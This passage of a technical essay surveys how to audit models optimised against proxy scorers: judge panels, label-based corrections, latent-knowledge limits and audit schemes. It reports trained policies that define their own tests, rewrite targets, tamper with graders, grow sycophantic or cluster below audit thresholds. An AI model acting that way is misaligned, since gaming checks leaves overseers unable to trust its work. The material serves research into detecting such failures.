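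Langevin and colleagues pointed out that this conclusion assumes the classifiers agreed to begin with. They set aside 10% of the molecules before training and scored them with all three classifiers. For one target, the protein EGFR, even the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, scored below 0.2 with the classifier trained on the other half. No search had altered these molecules, so a search that found more like them would produce a gap between the scores without exploiting anything new.

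To see whether this could explain the whole gap, the researchers looked up the control scores of ordinary molecules with the same optimisation scores as the generated ones. This gave them a range of control scores to expect at each stage of the search, and the generated molecules' scores never fell below that range.

This check separates two effects that can both contribute to a gap. Selecting for a high score always favours a classifier's existing errors, as in the simple model with independent errors, but a search may also find errors that hardly occur among ordinary molecules. Langevin and colleagues didn't need the second effect to explain the gap, but they didn't rule it out. The EGFR data contained 842 molecules, only 40 of them active, so a tenth of the data would include about four active ones. The researchers added structural variants of the held-out molecules to get smoother estimates,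 but there is still little evidence about high-scoring molecules. A more recent review, *Generative Deep Learning for de Novo Drug Design*, still lists exploitation of the scoring function as a risk.

In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built two tasks in which the classifiers agreed on held-out molecules from the start. The same search programs produced hardly any gap. However, they also started the searches from the held-out molecules instead of a general chemical database, so the agreement between classifiers may not be the only reason the gap was so small.

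Under either interpretation, the optimised score is a poor predictor of which molecules will work, but the remedies differ. If the classifiers already disagree on ordinary molecules, the developer needs better data or classifiers. If the search creates the disagreement, limiting the search could help. The control classifiers were no more accurate than the one they were checking, so a low control score casts doubt on a molecule but doesn't show that it is inactive. Showing that would take a laboratory test.

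Using separate data for the control solves only part of the problem. *Biases in Evaluation of Molecular Optimization Methods and Bias Reduction Strategies*, by Kajino, Miyaguchi and Osogami, studies the common practice of using one predictor to both guide and evaluate a search, and identifies two biases. *Automated patent extraction powers generative modeling in focused chemical spaces* (2023) explains that reusing bias comes from training and evaluating on the same data, while misspecification bias arises because the predictor is unreliable on molecules far from its training data. A control trained on different molecules avoids reusing bias, but it may make the same mistakes as the original on molecules unlike any in either model's training data.

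In Langevin and colleagues' second experiment, a search program also generated bad molecules in one of the tasks where the control scores kept up with the optimised score. The molecules had long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds and repeated rings, which made them unsuitable as drugs. All three classifiers predicted only activity against the target, so comparing their scores could not reveal this problem.

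## How can the stronger evaluator be checked?

In the last of the molecule experiments, three classifiers agreed on molecules that were unsuitable as drugs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that when all the judges in a panel share an error like this, nothing computed from their scores, including how much they disagree, can reveal it.

The proof treats each score as a sum:

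judge's score = quality + judge's error

Statistics computed from the judges' scores can't determine the error the judges share, because different shared errors can produce the same scores. Each score is the answer's quality plus the judge's error. For any nonzero function h that gives each answer a number and averages zero across the answers, adding h to each answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves every score the same.

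Suppose three judges give the essay about Neith scores of 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. The essay's true quality might be 1.8, with errors of −0.1, 0 and 0.1, or it might be −0.8, with errors of 2.5, 2.6 and 2.7. The judges disagree by the same small amount in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an auditor needs either information from outside the panel, such as expert labels or an answer key, or an assumption about the errors.

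### How many judges does a panel amount to?

Averaging a panel's scores does reduce the errors that the judges make separately. Suppose the errors of J judges are equally variable and have an average correlation of ρ. The panel's average is then as accurate as the average of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Three judges with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4. A hundred would count as 1.66, and no number of them could exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67.

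Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated across nine language models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as the right answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

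The annotators split almost evenly on some items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli found much the same result, 2.0 effective judges, on answer pairs from RewardBench.

Panels can still be useful. In best-of-32 tests on maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of five reward models picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models did on average. It also overstated the quality of its picks by a smaller margin.

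A common way to check a reference evaluator is to measure how often it agrees with other evaluators, as Wang and colleagues did. Their two reference models agreed on 91.4% of 444 answer pairs. Two judges from the unrelated Gemma family agreed with the averaged reference score on 85.4% and 86.4% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5, from another family, agreed on 87.0% of the pairs it decided. However, it often switched its choice when the order of the answers changed, and counting those pairs as half agreement lowers the figure to about 79%.

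Such comparisons can expose the quirks of one evaluator. For example, the Qwen-based reference model favoured Qwen answers by about 0.05 standard deviations relative to the Llama-based one. But two evaluators can agree often even if both have high error rates. Two evaluators that are each wrong on 7% of pairs, but never on the same pair, agree on 86%. Two that are each wrong on 20% of pairs also agree on 86% if they are both wrong on the same 13%. All the evaluators in this comparison were language models, so they may well share some errors.

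### When noise looks like a shared error

Measuring how strongly judges' errors correlate requires knowing the true quality of the answers. Kohli had human annotations, but for open-ended answers, researchers often use a stronger evaluator's score instead. Noise in that score makes the judges' errors look more correlated than they are.

Suppose three judges and the reference evaluator all make independent errors with variance 1. Each judge's measured error is its real error minus the reference's, so when the reference scores an answer 2 points too low, all three measured errors rise by 2 points. Each measured error has a variance of 2, and any two have a covariance of 1. The judges' errors therefore appear to have a correlation of 0.5, and the panel seems to count as 1.5 independent judges instead of 3.

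Afrin and Shihab show that a second reference can remove this effect. The researcher measures one judge's error against reference A and another's against reference B, then calculates the covariance of the two measurements. If the references' errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, they don't affect the covariance, so the result is the covariance of the judges' real errors, which is zero in this example. In a simulation with four judges, the true variance of the panel's average error was 0.625. The estimate was 1.626 with one noisy reference and 0.623 with two.

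The independence assumption is most credible when the two references work differently, such as a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem and a reward model that reads the whole solution. It is much less credible for two similar language models. If both references share an error with the judges, that error cancels out of every measurement, so the panel looks better than it is. A reference's independent noise has the opposite effect, making the judges' shared error look larger than it is.

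The noise problem affects one of Afrin and Shihab's results. They found that four reward models from three families counted as only about 1.5 judges, but they measured the errors against a single held-out reward model, so the true figure may be higher. They also tried to use two references to guarantee a limit on a panel's error on maths problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a precise one would need about 100,000.

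### Correcting the reference with expert labels

An auditor who mainly wants to know the average quality of a policy's answers doesn't need to find out why the reference is wrong. It is enough to measure its average error on a random sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For an average, the formula is

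corrected mean = reference's mean on all outputs − (reference's mean − experts' mean on the labelled outputs)

Suppose the reference approves 70% of 10,000 optimised outputs, for a mean of 0.70. Experts label a random 200 of them, with these results:

| | Reference approves | Reference rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts approve | 104 | 6 | 110 |
| Experts reject | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Total | 144 | 56 | 200 |

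On these 200 outputs, the reference's scores average 0.72 and the experts' scores average 0.55. The reference therefore scores 0.17 too high on average, and the corrected mean is 0.70 − 0.17 = 0.53.

The uncertainty comes from both samples. The difference between the reference's verdict and the experts' is +1 on 40 outputs, −1 on 6 and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.20. The reference's verdicts on the full set have a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The 95% interval is therefore

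0.53 ± 1.96 × √(0.20/200 + 0.21/10,000) ≈ 0.53 ± 0.06

Without the correction, the interval would be 0.70 ± 0.01, which is much narrower but centred on the wrong value. Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected mean comes from the 200 labels, so scoring another million outputs with the reference would hardly reduce it.

The labelled outputs must come from the optimised policy, because the method assumes the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same source. Suppose the experts had instead labelled 200 outputs from the starting policy and approved 60% of them, while the reference approved 65%. The measured error would be only 0.05, and the "corrected" mean for the optimised outputs would be 0.65 instead of 0.53. Optimisation favours answers that evaluators overrate, so the reference's error before training can be a poor guide to its error afterwards. Labelling only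 suspicious-looking outputs would also bias the correction, because they wouldn't be a random sample.

Measuring the gain from optimisation requires expert labels for outputs from before and after optimisation. In this example, the reference's mean score rises by 0.05, from 0.65 to 0.70, while the corrected mean falls by 0.07, from 0.60 to 0.53. If both corrected means have a margin of 0.06, the change is −0.07 ± 0.09. That is enough to reject the gain of 0.05, but not to be confident that quality fell.

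A different correction uses the reference's error rates. If it approves a fraction t of good outputs and a fraction f of bad ones, the true share of good outputs is

(share approved − f) / (t − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for a judge's error rates in this way and shows that the result can remain unbiased even if the labelled outputs come from a different source. The proportion of good outputs can change, but t and f have to stay the same, which is doubtful after optimisation. Suppose the reference approved 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones before training. Applying these rates to the optimised outputs gives (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 0.67. This is again far too high, because the reference now approves 40 of 90 bad outputs, or 44%.

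When the labels do come from the right outputs, both corrections are valid and differ mainly in precision. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, work out when prediction-powered estimates have the lower variance. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends prediction-powered inference to a more complicated case, search results, where people judge single documents but the measure applies to a whole query.

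All these methods correct the reference towards the experts' verdicts, so if the experts and the reference both overrate an answer, the error remains.

### How many labels can a judge save?

In the example, 200 expert labels without the reference would give 0.55 ± 0.07. The correction narrows that to ± 0.06, about as much as adding 40 labels would.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such savings have a ceiling. They consider verdicts of right or wrong and methods that are unbiased. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, a judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

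1 / (1 − r²)

In the example, r is about 0.56, so an estimate from the 200 labels and the judge's scores can be at most as precise as one from about 290 labels alone, however many outputs the judge scores. The simple correction, which gives the judge's scores a weight of 1, doesn't reach this limit, but a weight of about 0.6 comes close.

The limit on how much a judge can help is lowest for the best policies. If a judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the policy's answers are, r² (the squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels) can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels. Suppose 90 of a policy's 100 answers are right, and the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also 10 right ones. Its verdicts are 90% correct, but half of its rejections are mistakes, and it can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1.8.

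In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible saving was below a factor of two in nearly every case. The clearest exceptions involved strong models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. A judge can also save more if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, because the judge can then be more accurate than the policy.

High agreement with experts doesn't guarantee either a large saving or a small bias. A judge that agrees with experts 90% of the time can overstate a policy's success rate by 10 percentage points if all its errors are in the policy's favour. A judge can also rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades policies against its own answers. Policies A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 15. A agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including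 15 that A and the judge both get wrong, while B agrees with the judge on 85. The judge therefore scores A, the worse policy, 10 points higher.

### Tests with known answers

An auditor can check the reference evaluator without experts when the questions have a reliable answer key. The auditor optimises answers to those questions, has the evaluator score them without seeing the key, and compares its verdicts with the key.

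Afrin and Shihab tested two reference models, one based on Llama and the other on Mistral, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small policy model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each reference ranked them. For problems with at least one correct solution, the top-ranked solution was correct 73% of the time for one reference and 66% for the other. The figure was 62% for a panel of DeBERTa reward models, the kind of evaluator that such references would audit, so at least one of the references was barely better than the panel.

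Results on tasks with an answer key may not carry over to tasks without one. The two references' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on the maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one reference must be a poor guide to quality there, and the maths results don't show which. The test also works only if the policy's answers vary in quality. Afrin and Shihab tried a coding benchmark too, but none of the policy's programs passed, so a good evaluator had no correct program to rank above the others.

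Wang and colleagues' questions about nonexistent laws and novels also have a known answer, since any specific detail must be invented. On the starting policies' answers, the reference scored invented details 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest uncertainty on average. After the Qwen policy had trained against the Llama reward model, the gap on its answers was only 0.26 to 0.67 standard deviations. A test that used only the starting policies' answers would therefore have overstated how reliable the reference was on the trained policy's answers.

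A known-answer test can also measure shared error directly. Suppose the auditor collects 200 wrong answers that the reward model scored above a correct answer to the same question, and the reference also scores 60 of them (30%) above the correct answer. If it does so for only 10% of other wrong answers, the two evaluators share errors. The 30% figure is more relevant to the audit because optimisation selects answers that the reward model overrates.

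### Planting errors

For questions without an answer key, the auditor can take answers that experts have checked carefully and insert a known error into some of them, such as a reversed conclusion or a citation of a paper that doesn't exist. The stronger evaluator then scores both versions. A good evaluator should mark down most of the damaged answers and few of the intact ones.

A check of the evaluator needs to measure both how often it catches errors and how often it wrongly rejects sound answers. Suppose one evaluator catches 50 of 100 planted errors and wrongly rejects 10 of 100 sound answers, while a stricter one catches 80 and wrongly rejects 30. If a tenth of the policy's answers are bad, then out of 1,000 answers the first evaluator misses 50 bad ones and wrongly rejects 90 sound ones, for 140 mistakes. The stricter one misses only 20 but wrongly rejects 270, for 290 mistakes. The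 same trade-off appeared when Im's stronger judge was given the company's policy document.

Planted errors are often easier to find than those that optimisation produces. Someone who plants an error by changing a number in a sound answer usually leaves in statements that contradict the new number. The programs in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues contained errors that remained after hundreds of rounds of selection for passing simple tests. A harder test would use errors that the reference is known to have trouble with. For example, on questions with an answer key, the auditor can sample a hundred answers and find the wrong one that the reference scores highest. If the reference often scores that answer above every correct one, it would be unsafe to optimise against. It may still be good enough for rescoring, since the policy in an audit is optimised for the proxy score rather than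 the reference score.

The same method can test human experts. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already merged, so if they also accepted 68% of a model's changes, that would not show that the rest were worse than human work.

### Helping human judges

The quality of expert labels depends on the conditions in which the experts work. In the reading task by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, for example, people had only three minutes to check a long passage. Giving experts more time is the simplest remedy, but it makes each label more expensive.

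Tools can help where the judges' usual checks are too weak. In the programming task of the same study, people wrote far fewer tests than the full test sets contained. A tool that generates dozens of unusual inputs and runs them could make up part of that difference. A search engine or access to the cited sources would similarly help judges check factual answers. The judges also need enough time to use the extra information.

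Another model can reduce the judge's searching by writing a critique that lists possible faults in the answer, with evidence for each. The judge then has to check only the items on the list. For the Venus essay, the critique might cite an astronomical catalogue that lists no moons for Venus. Looking that up takes a minute, whereas checking five paragraphs of invented measurements could take an hour.

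Critiques can also mislead judges. The model that writes them may miss the same errors as the reference and list only a few trivial faults, which could make a bad answer look thoroughly checked. It may also raise false objections that a hurried judge accepts. To measure both effects, an auditor can plant errors in some answers, randomly assign judges to work with or without critiques, and compare how many errors they catch and how many sound answers they reject. Some of the answers should come from the optimised policy, because critiques that help judges find ordinary mistakes may not help them find errors that one evaluator has already missed.

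If judges with more time, tools or critiques reach different verdicts from unaided judges on the same optimised answers, the unaided labels were probably unreliable. If the verdicts don't change, the labels may be right, or the help may have been too weak to reveal any errors.

### Training a model to report what it knows

A strong model may give an answer a high score even when it has internal information that the answer is wrong. If developers could train the model to report that information honestly, they could check answers that no expert can judge. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" refers to facts that the people asking can't observe.

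Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a limit on using feedback to elicit a model's latent knowledge. They call a model honest if it always gives the answer it believes most probable. They worry about getting an evaluation simulator instead, which gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

One example is a model trained to predict whether code works, using labels from a human engineer. If every label in the training data is right, an honest model, which predicts whether the code works, gives the same answers on that data as an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's label, and both earn the same reward. They differ only when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the fault, while the evaluation simulator calls the code correct. Since the training data contains no such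 code, the feedback does not favour either model.

The theorem covers any training method that does not favour any one model over another among those that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, the method may produce an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator's mistakes in training are regular enough to learn, every model that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator.

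The proof assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may represent the world very differently from people, which could make honesty hard even to define. They also assume that models respond optimally to any change in their environment, which no real model does.

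The theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible when training uses a perfect evaluator, but not how likely one is. Ordinary training might favour honest models, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, but correct answers in training can't confirm that it has. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that use something other than behaviour, such as reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity.

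Known-answer tests have the same limitation, because an evaluation simulator would pass any test whose answers the evaluator can work out and catch any planted error the evaluator can recognise.

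## How should a limited number of expensive scores be used?

Even a reference evaluator that passes every check is too expensive to run on every answer. If a developer can afford 200 reference scores for 10,000 optimised answers, which answers to rescore depends on what the scores are for. Measuring the proxy-reference gap requires a representative sample of all the answers. For finding or correcting the reward model's errors, it is better to focus on answers where errors are likely or would do the most damage.

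### Measuring the gap or finding errors

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 answers look suspicious, perhaps because a second reward model scores them much lower. The proxy overrates these answers by 1.5 on average and the other 9,000 by 0.2, for an overall average of 0.33, but the auditor doesn't know this. Also suppose 30% of the suspicious answers and 2% of the others contain a serious error.

A random sample of 200 answers gives an unbiased estimate of the average overrating, which is 0.33, but finds only about 10 serious errors. Scoring 200 suspicious answers instead finds about 60, but the average overrating in that sample is 1.5, and the auditor learns nothing about the other 9,000 answers.

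The auditor can also sample 100 answers from each group, which finds about 32 errors. The plain average of these 200 scores is 0.85, which is far too high, but reweighting corrects it. Each suspicious answer had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so it stands for 10 answers. Each of the others had a 1 in 90 chance and stands for 90. The estimate is then

(100 × 10 × 1.5 + 100 × 90 × 0.2) / 10,000 = 0.33

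Reweighting works whenever the auditor knows every answer's chance of selection and none of these chances is zero. Reweighting the starting answers in the same way and subtracting one estimate from the other gives the gap. The estimates can be noisy, because one unusual answer with a weight of 90 can change an estimate a lot.

### Can the proxy's own record show where to look?

Targeting requires some sign of where the errors are, and the easiest place to look is the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that this record alone can't reveal errors when a model is trained against an automatic verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones.

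Suppose the verifier accepts 100 programs. Training uses only the verifier's verdicts, so the training record would look the same whether all 100 programs work or 30 of them fail. Any alarm computed from that record would go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record can be guaranteed to make failing programs rarer without also making working ones rarer.

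The proof treats every set of true verdicts consistent with the verifier as possible. An auditor can rule out many of these sets by checking some answers or by assuming that programs which tamper with their tests are wrong. Moya and colleagues also show that checking early helps, because wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers. Training can therefore push harder towards wrong answers as they become more common.

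### Checking where a false pass gains most

Li and colleagues chose which answers to check based on how much an error would affect training. In both of their tasks, the policy could pass a low-resource check without solving the problem. In the LeetCode programming task, it could supply its own test function. In Countdown-Code, it had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could rewrite the target in its solution file. A full check could detect both tricks.

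The training method was group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In the LeetCode task, the policy writes a group of 16 programs for each problem. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the program's advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If k of K answers pass and the rest get the same lower reward, each pass has an advantage of

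√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

A false pass gets the largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. With K = 16 answers per group, a lone pass has an advantage of 3.75, while each of 12 passes has only 0.56. If all 16 pass, the advantage is zero because their scores are equal. If all the passes are false, 12 full checks can remove a total advantage of 45 from twelve groups with one pass each, but only 6.7 from one group with 12 passes.

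Li and colleagues tested a rule that checks whole groups in order of their number of passes, fewest first, until it has checked a fixed fraction of all passes (33% for LeetCode and 28% for Countdown-Code). They compared this rule with checking groups in random order, using the same fraction and penalty. All runs lasted 40 steps and started from policies for which about a quarter of answers were false passes. The LeetCode ranges in the table cover three random seeds, and the other rows show single runs.

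| Task | Passes that get the full check | False passes, last ten steps | Full checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | None | 53% | 0 |
| LeetCode | Random groups | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| LeetCode | Groups with fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| Countdown-Code | Random groups | 50% | 2,368 |
| Countdown-Code | Groups with fewest passes first | 0.1% | 1,403 |
| Countdown-Code | All | 0.1% | 5,089 |

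Checking individual LeetCode passes at random also failed, with 46% to 56% false passes at the end. Targeting needed fewer checks partly because it worked, since the budget is a fraction of all passes and shrinks as false passes disappear. In the first five steps, when the policies were still similar, 55% to 63% of the targeted checks found a false pass, compared with 44% to 46% of the random ones. The difference is modest, so much of the benefit probably came from checking the passes that gained most.

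The penalty for a caught false pass mattered as much as the choice of groups to check. In LeetCode, a pass earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If all of a group's passes are false and each is reduced to 0.5, all 16 answers get the same reward and the group has no effect on training. Li and colleagues instead gave caught answers −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, so the original advantages in such a group are exactly reversed. They checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, in one run with each reward. False passes ended at 46% with a reward of 0.5 and at 0.04% with −2.5.

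### Why reweighting can hurt training

Random checks can also work in training if the penalty is reweighted, as in the measurement example. In Countdown-Code, a pass received a reward of 1.2, and the target reward for a false pass was −0.8. If each pass has a 28% chance of being checked, a reward of −5.94 for each false pass that is caught brings the average reward for a false pass to 0.72 × 1.2 + 0.28 × (−5.94) ≈ −0.8.

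These reweighted random checks reduced false passes to below 1% with about as many checks as the targeted rule, but the resulting policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than policies trained with that rule. Checking every pass, which has the same target without the randomness, came within about two points of the targeted rule. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the shortfall to noise. Reweighting works well for estimating an average, but in training, a few answers with very large penalties can distort the updates.

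Li and colleagues contrast their rule with earlier work by Sakib and colleagues, who wanted to estimate precisely the training signal that full checks would give. To reduce the noise in that estimate, Sakib and colleagues favoured groups with more passes, whereas the rule that worked best for suppressing false passes favoured groups with fewer.

### Frequent mild audits or rare severe ones?

When Wang and colleagues tested audits with learned reward models, targeting seemed to matter much less. They trained the Qwen policy against the Qwen reward model and rescored some of its answers during training. An audited answer received its reference score instead of its proxy score, minus a penalty if the proxy score was higher than the reference score by more than a set tolerance.

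Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 2.0 and a reference score of 0.5, and the tolerance is 0.5. The proxy score is 1.5 above the reference score, which exceeds the tolerance by 1.0. With a penalty of 5 per unit of excess, the answer's reward is 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, and with a penalty of 50 it is −49.5.

The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine but kept their product at 1, so the expected fine for a given answer stayed the same. They also tried targeted audits, which rescored an answer if the Qwen reward model scored it much higher than a Llama one did. Separate judges then compared the final answers with those from before training. The table's counts of rescored answers are approximate, calculated from the audit rates and the 307,200 answers in each run.

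| Audits | Answers rescored | Fine per unit | Final reference score | Judges prefer final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 1.67 | 66.6% |
| Random, 2% | 6,000 | 50 | 1.72 | 67.2% |
| Random, 5% | 15,000 | 20 | 1.71 | 70.9% |
| Random, 20% | 61,000 | 5 | 1.90 | 71.4% |
| Random, 5%, no fine | 15,000 | 0 | 1.73 | 68.0% |
| Targeted, 8.2% | 25,000 | 20 | 1.67 | 73.1% |
| Every answer | 307,000 | 0 | 2.24 | 75.7% |

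Among the random audits with fines, a tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the judges' preference by 3.9 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 6.5). Rare audits with severe fines were hardly better than no audits. Wang and colleagues again partly blame noise, because a few answers with huge fines dominated the updates. Replacing the proxy score with the reference score in 5% of cases, without any fines, added only 1.4 points, so the fines seem to matter more than the extra reference scores.

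Wang and colleagues conclude that random audits are as efficient as targeted ones, because each thousand audits added about 0.28 points at the 5% random rate and 0.26 with targeting. But returns diminish quickly. Random audits at 20% used 2.4 times as many reference scores as targeted audits and produced a lower preference rate, although their fine was also milder. Targeted audits led 5% random audits by 2.3 points, with an interval from −1.0 to 5.3. Targeting could therefore have a useful benefit, but these results don't show that it helps.

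Targeting had other disadvantages. The researchers set the threshold to select 5% of the starting policy's answers, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, so the audit rate rose to 8.2%, which raised the cost. A policy might also learn to stay just below the threshold. Wang and colleagues found 3.7% more answers than expected just below it, compared with 0.1% under random audits, but the difference could be due to chance.

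### Why the two studies differ

Li and colleagues faced a single, clear-cut error that was already common. Such an error keeps spreading unless checks reverse the overall push towards it. Even the targeted rule failed when it could check only 10% of passes, leaving false passes at 40% and 45% in two runs, but checking 20% nearly eliminated them. Wang and colleagues started from a policy that had not yet trained against the reward model, and its errors were a matter of degree, including formatting, length and invented details. A random audit can slightly reduce many small errors without having to reach such a threshold.

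Li and colleagues chose their targets by low pass count, which identifies errors that training would reinforce strongly. Wang and colleagues chose theirs by disagreement between reward models, which only identifies answers that may contain errors. Li and colleagues also had a reliable full check, whereas Wang and colleagues' reference score came from two reward models that can be wrong.

Both studies suggest that harsh penalties are a poor substitute for frequent checks. When Li and colleagues made the LeetCode penalty harsher at the 10% budget, changing it from −2.5 to −11.5, false passes fell to 2% but later returned. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so with a group of 16 every advantage stays above −3.75, however large the penalty. Multiplying the correction after that division worked in one run, so a stronger correction can help if the training method preserves its strength.

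### Stopping earlier or retraining the reward model

Choosing among four checkpoints by scoring each one's outputs on 500 prompts takes 2,000 reference scores and no new training. But stopping early leaves the reward model's errors in place, so it gives up any improvement that training against a better reward model could bring.

To correct those errors, a developer can have the reference evaluator compare the optimised policy's answers, add the comparisons to the training data, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. One round that covers a distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) gives a reference score of d(α − β log d). If k rounds cover d/k each, the total is

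k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd log k to the score. In the earlier example, a single round peaks at a score of 1.08. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 1.49, and each further doubling of the number of rounds would add 0.75.

The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add together. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the gain would grow without limit while each round covered almost no distance. The α term doesn't change, so retraining wouldn't reduce losses from ordinary selection on random error.

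*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF with a small policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reference model labelled answer pairs for 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model. The gap between the proxy and reference scores narrowed from round to round, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

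Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, though each round of reward model training then takes more compute. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons also beat the first round, so the gain didn't come only from more data. Comparisons of the current policy's answers seem especially useful, because they cover the kinds of answers that optimisation has started to produce.

Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, so the most successful runs don't test the size of the gain it predicts. They do support its prediction that retraining helps.

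The reference model defined true quality in these experiments. If the reference were fallible, the gap could also narrow because the retrained reward model had copied the reference's mistakes.

### Training a detector of overrated answers

A developer can instead leave the reward model unchanged and train a second model, a detector, to recognise answers that the reward model overrates. Kong and colleagues did this for robot movements, using 32,000 pairs of generated clips and actual executions to train and test both models. They labelled a movement as overrated if the reward model scored it at least 0.58, the execution scored at most 0.42, and the difference was at least 0.20. The detector learned to predict this label from the reward model's scores, their uncertainty and basic properties of the clip.

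Given one overrated movement and one that was not, the detector assigned the higher risk to the overrated one 77% of the time. The researchers used it to decide whether to replace an existing training example with the candidate the reward model scored highest. The detector reduced the share of replacements that were worse than the originals from 65% to 53%. Although this filter was fairly weak, it raised the trained policy's success rate from 74.8% to 76.2%, compared with 73.2% for training on the original examples alone.

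Collecting the actual executions takes the most resources. Kong and colleagues list as an open question how much new execution data is needed to adapt the detector when the models or proposed movements change.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that reads the reward model's activations. An adversarial policy learned to produce high-scoring answers that the detector would miss, while the detector learned to catch them. The researchers then used the detector during normal training to reduce the reward of suspicious answers.

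With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, ordinary training raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 34% to 68%. The rate was 36% with the detector and 43% with a reward model retrained once on the adversary's answers. On a programming task, the rate of cheating was 57% with ordinary training, 32% with the retrained reward model and 18% with the detector. The comparison doesn't include repeated retraining, which might have done better.

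The method needs few reference scores. Beigi and colleagues checked their examples of good answers against task-specific measures, but chose the bad examples using only the reward model's scores and activations. Choosing the bad examples by true task results instead worked no better. However, the developer needs access to the reward model's internals and has to train an adversary. A detector trained on sycophancy or length was only slightly better than chance at recognising cheating in code, so it could easily miss a new kind of exploit.

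### When the reference is no longer independent

All these uses put optimisation pressure on the reference evaluator. Choosing among four checkpoints applies little pressure, while using reference scores as rewards for 600 steps applies a great deal. Training a detector or reward model on reference scores applies it indirectly, because the policy can benefit from any of the evaluator's errors that the detector or reward model has learned.

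Wang and colleagues' results show how misleading the old measures can become. Random audits at 2% cut the capture index from 0.41 to 0.20, although separate judges saw almost no improvement. Targeted audits didn't raise the final reference score above its level without audits, but the judges preferred the resulting answers more often than those from any other partial audit. When every answer received its reference score as its reward, both measures improved, but without the judges, nobody could have told how much of the increase in reference score reflected better answers.

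A held-out evaluator also helps if it checks for different things. In Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs with randomly chosen groups, 84% to 95% of late answers defined their own tests, but only 36% to 52% were false passes. Most of the others also passed the real tests, so the full check approved them. But training had taught the policy to tamper with its grader, and a reviewer reading the code would notice this.

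A developer could therefore use a large reference model to choose checkpoints and retrain the reward model, and reserve 400 expert labels for the end. If experts label 200 random answers from before optimisation and 200 from after, the developer can estimate the change in approval rate to within about 10 percentage points, or more precisely if both samples use the same prompts. If the developer then keeps adjusting the training until the experts approve, their labels have become part of the optimisation too, and the final policy needs another independent evaluation.
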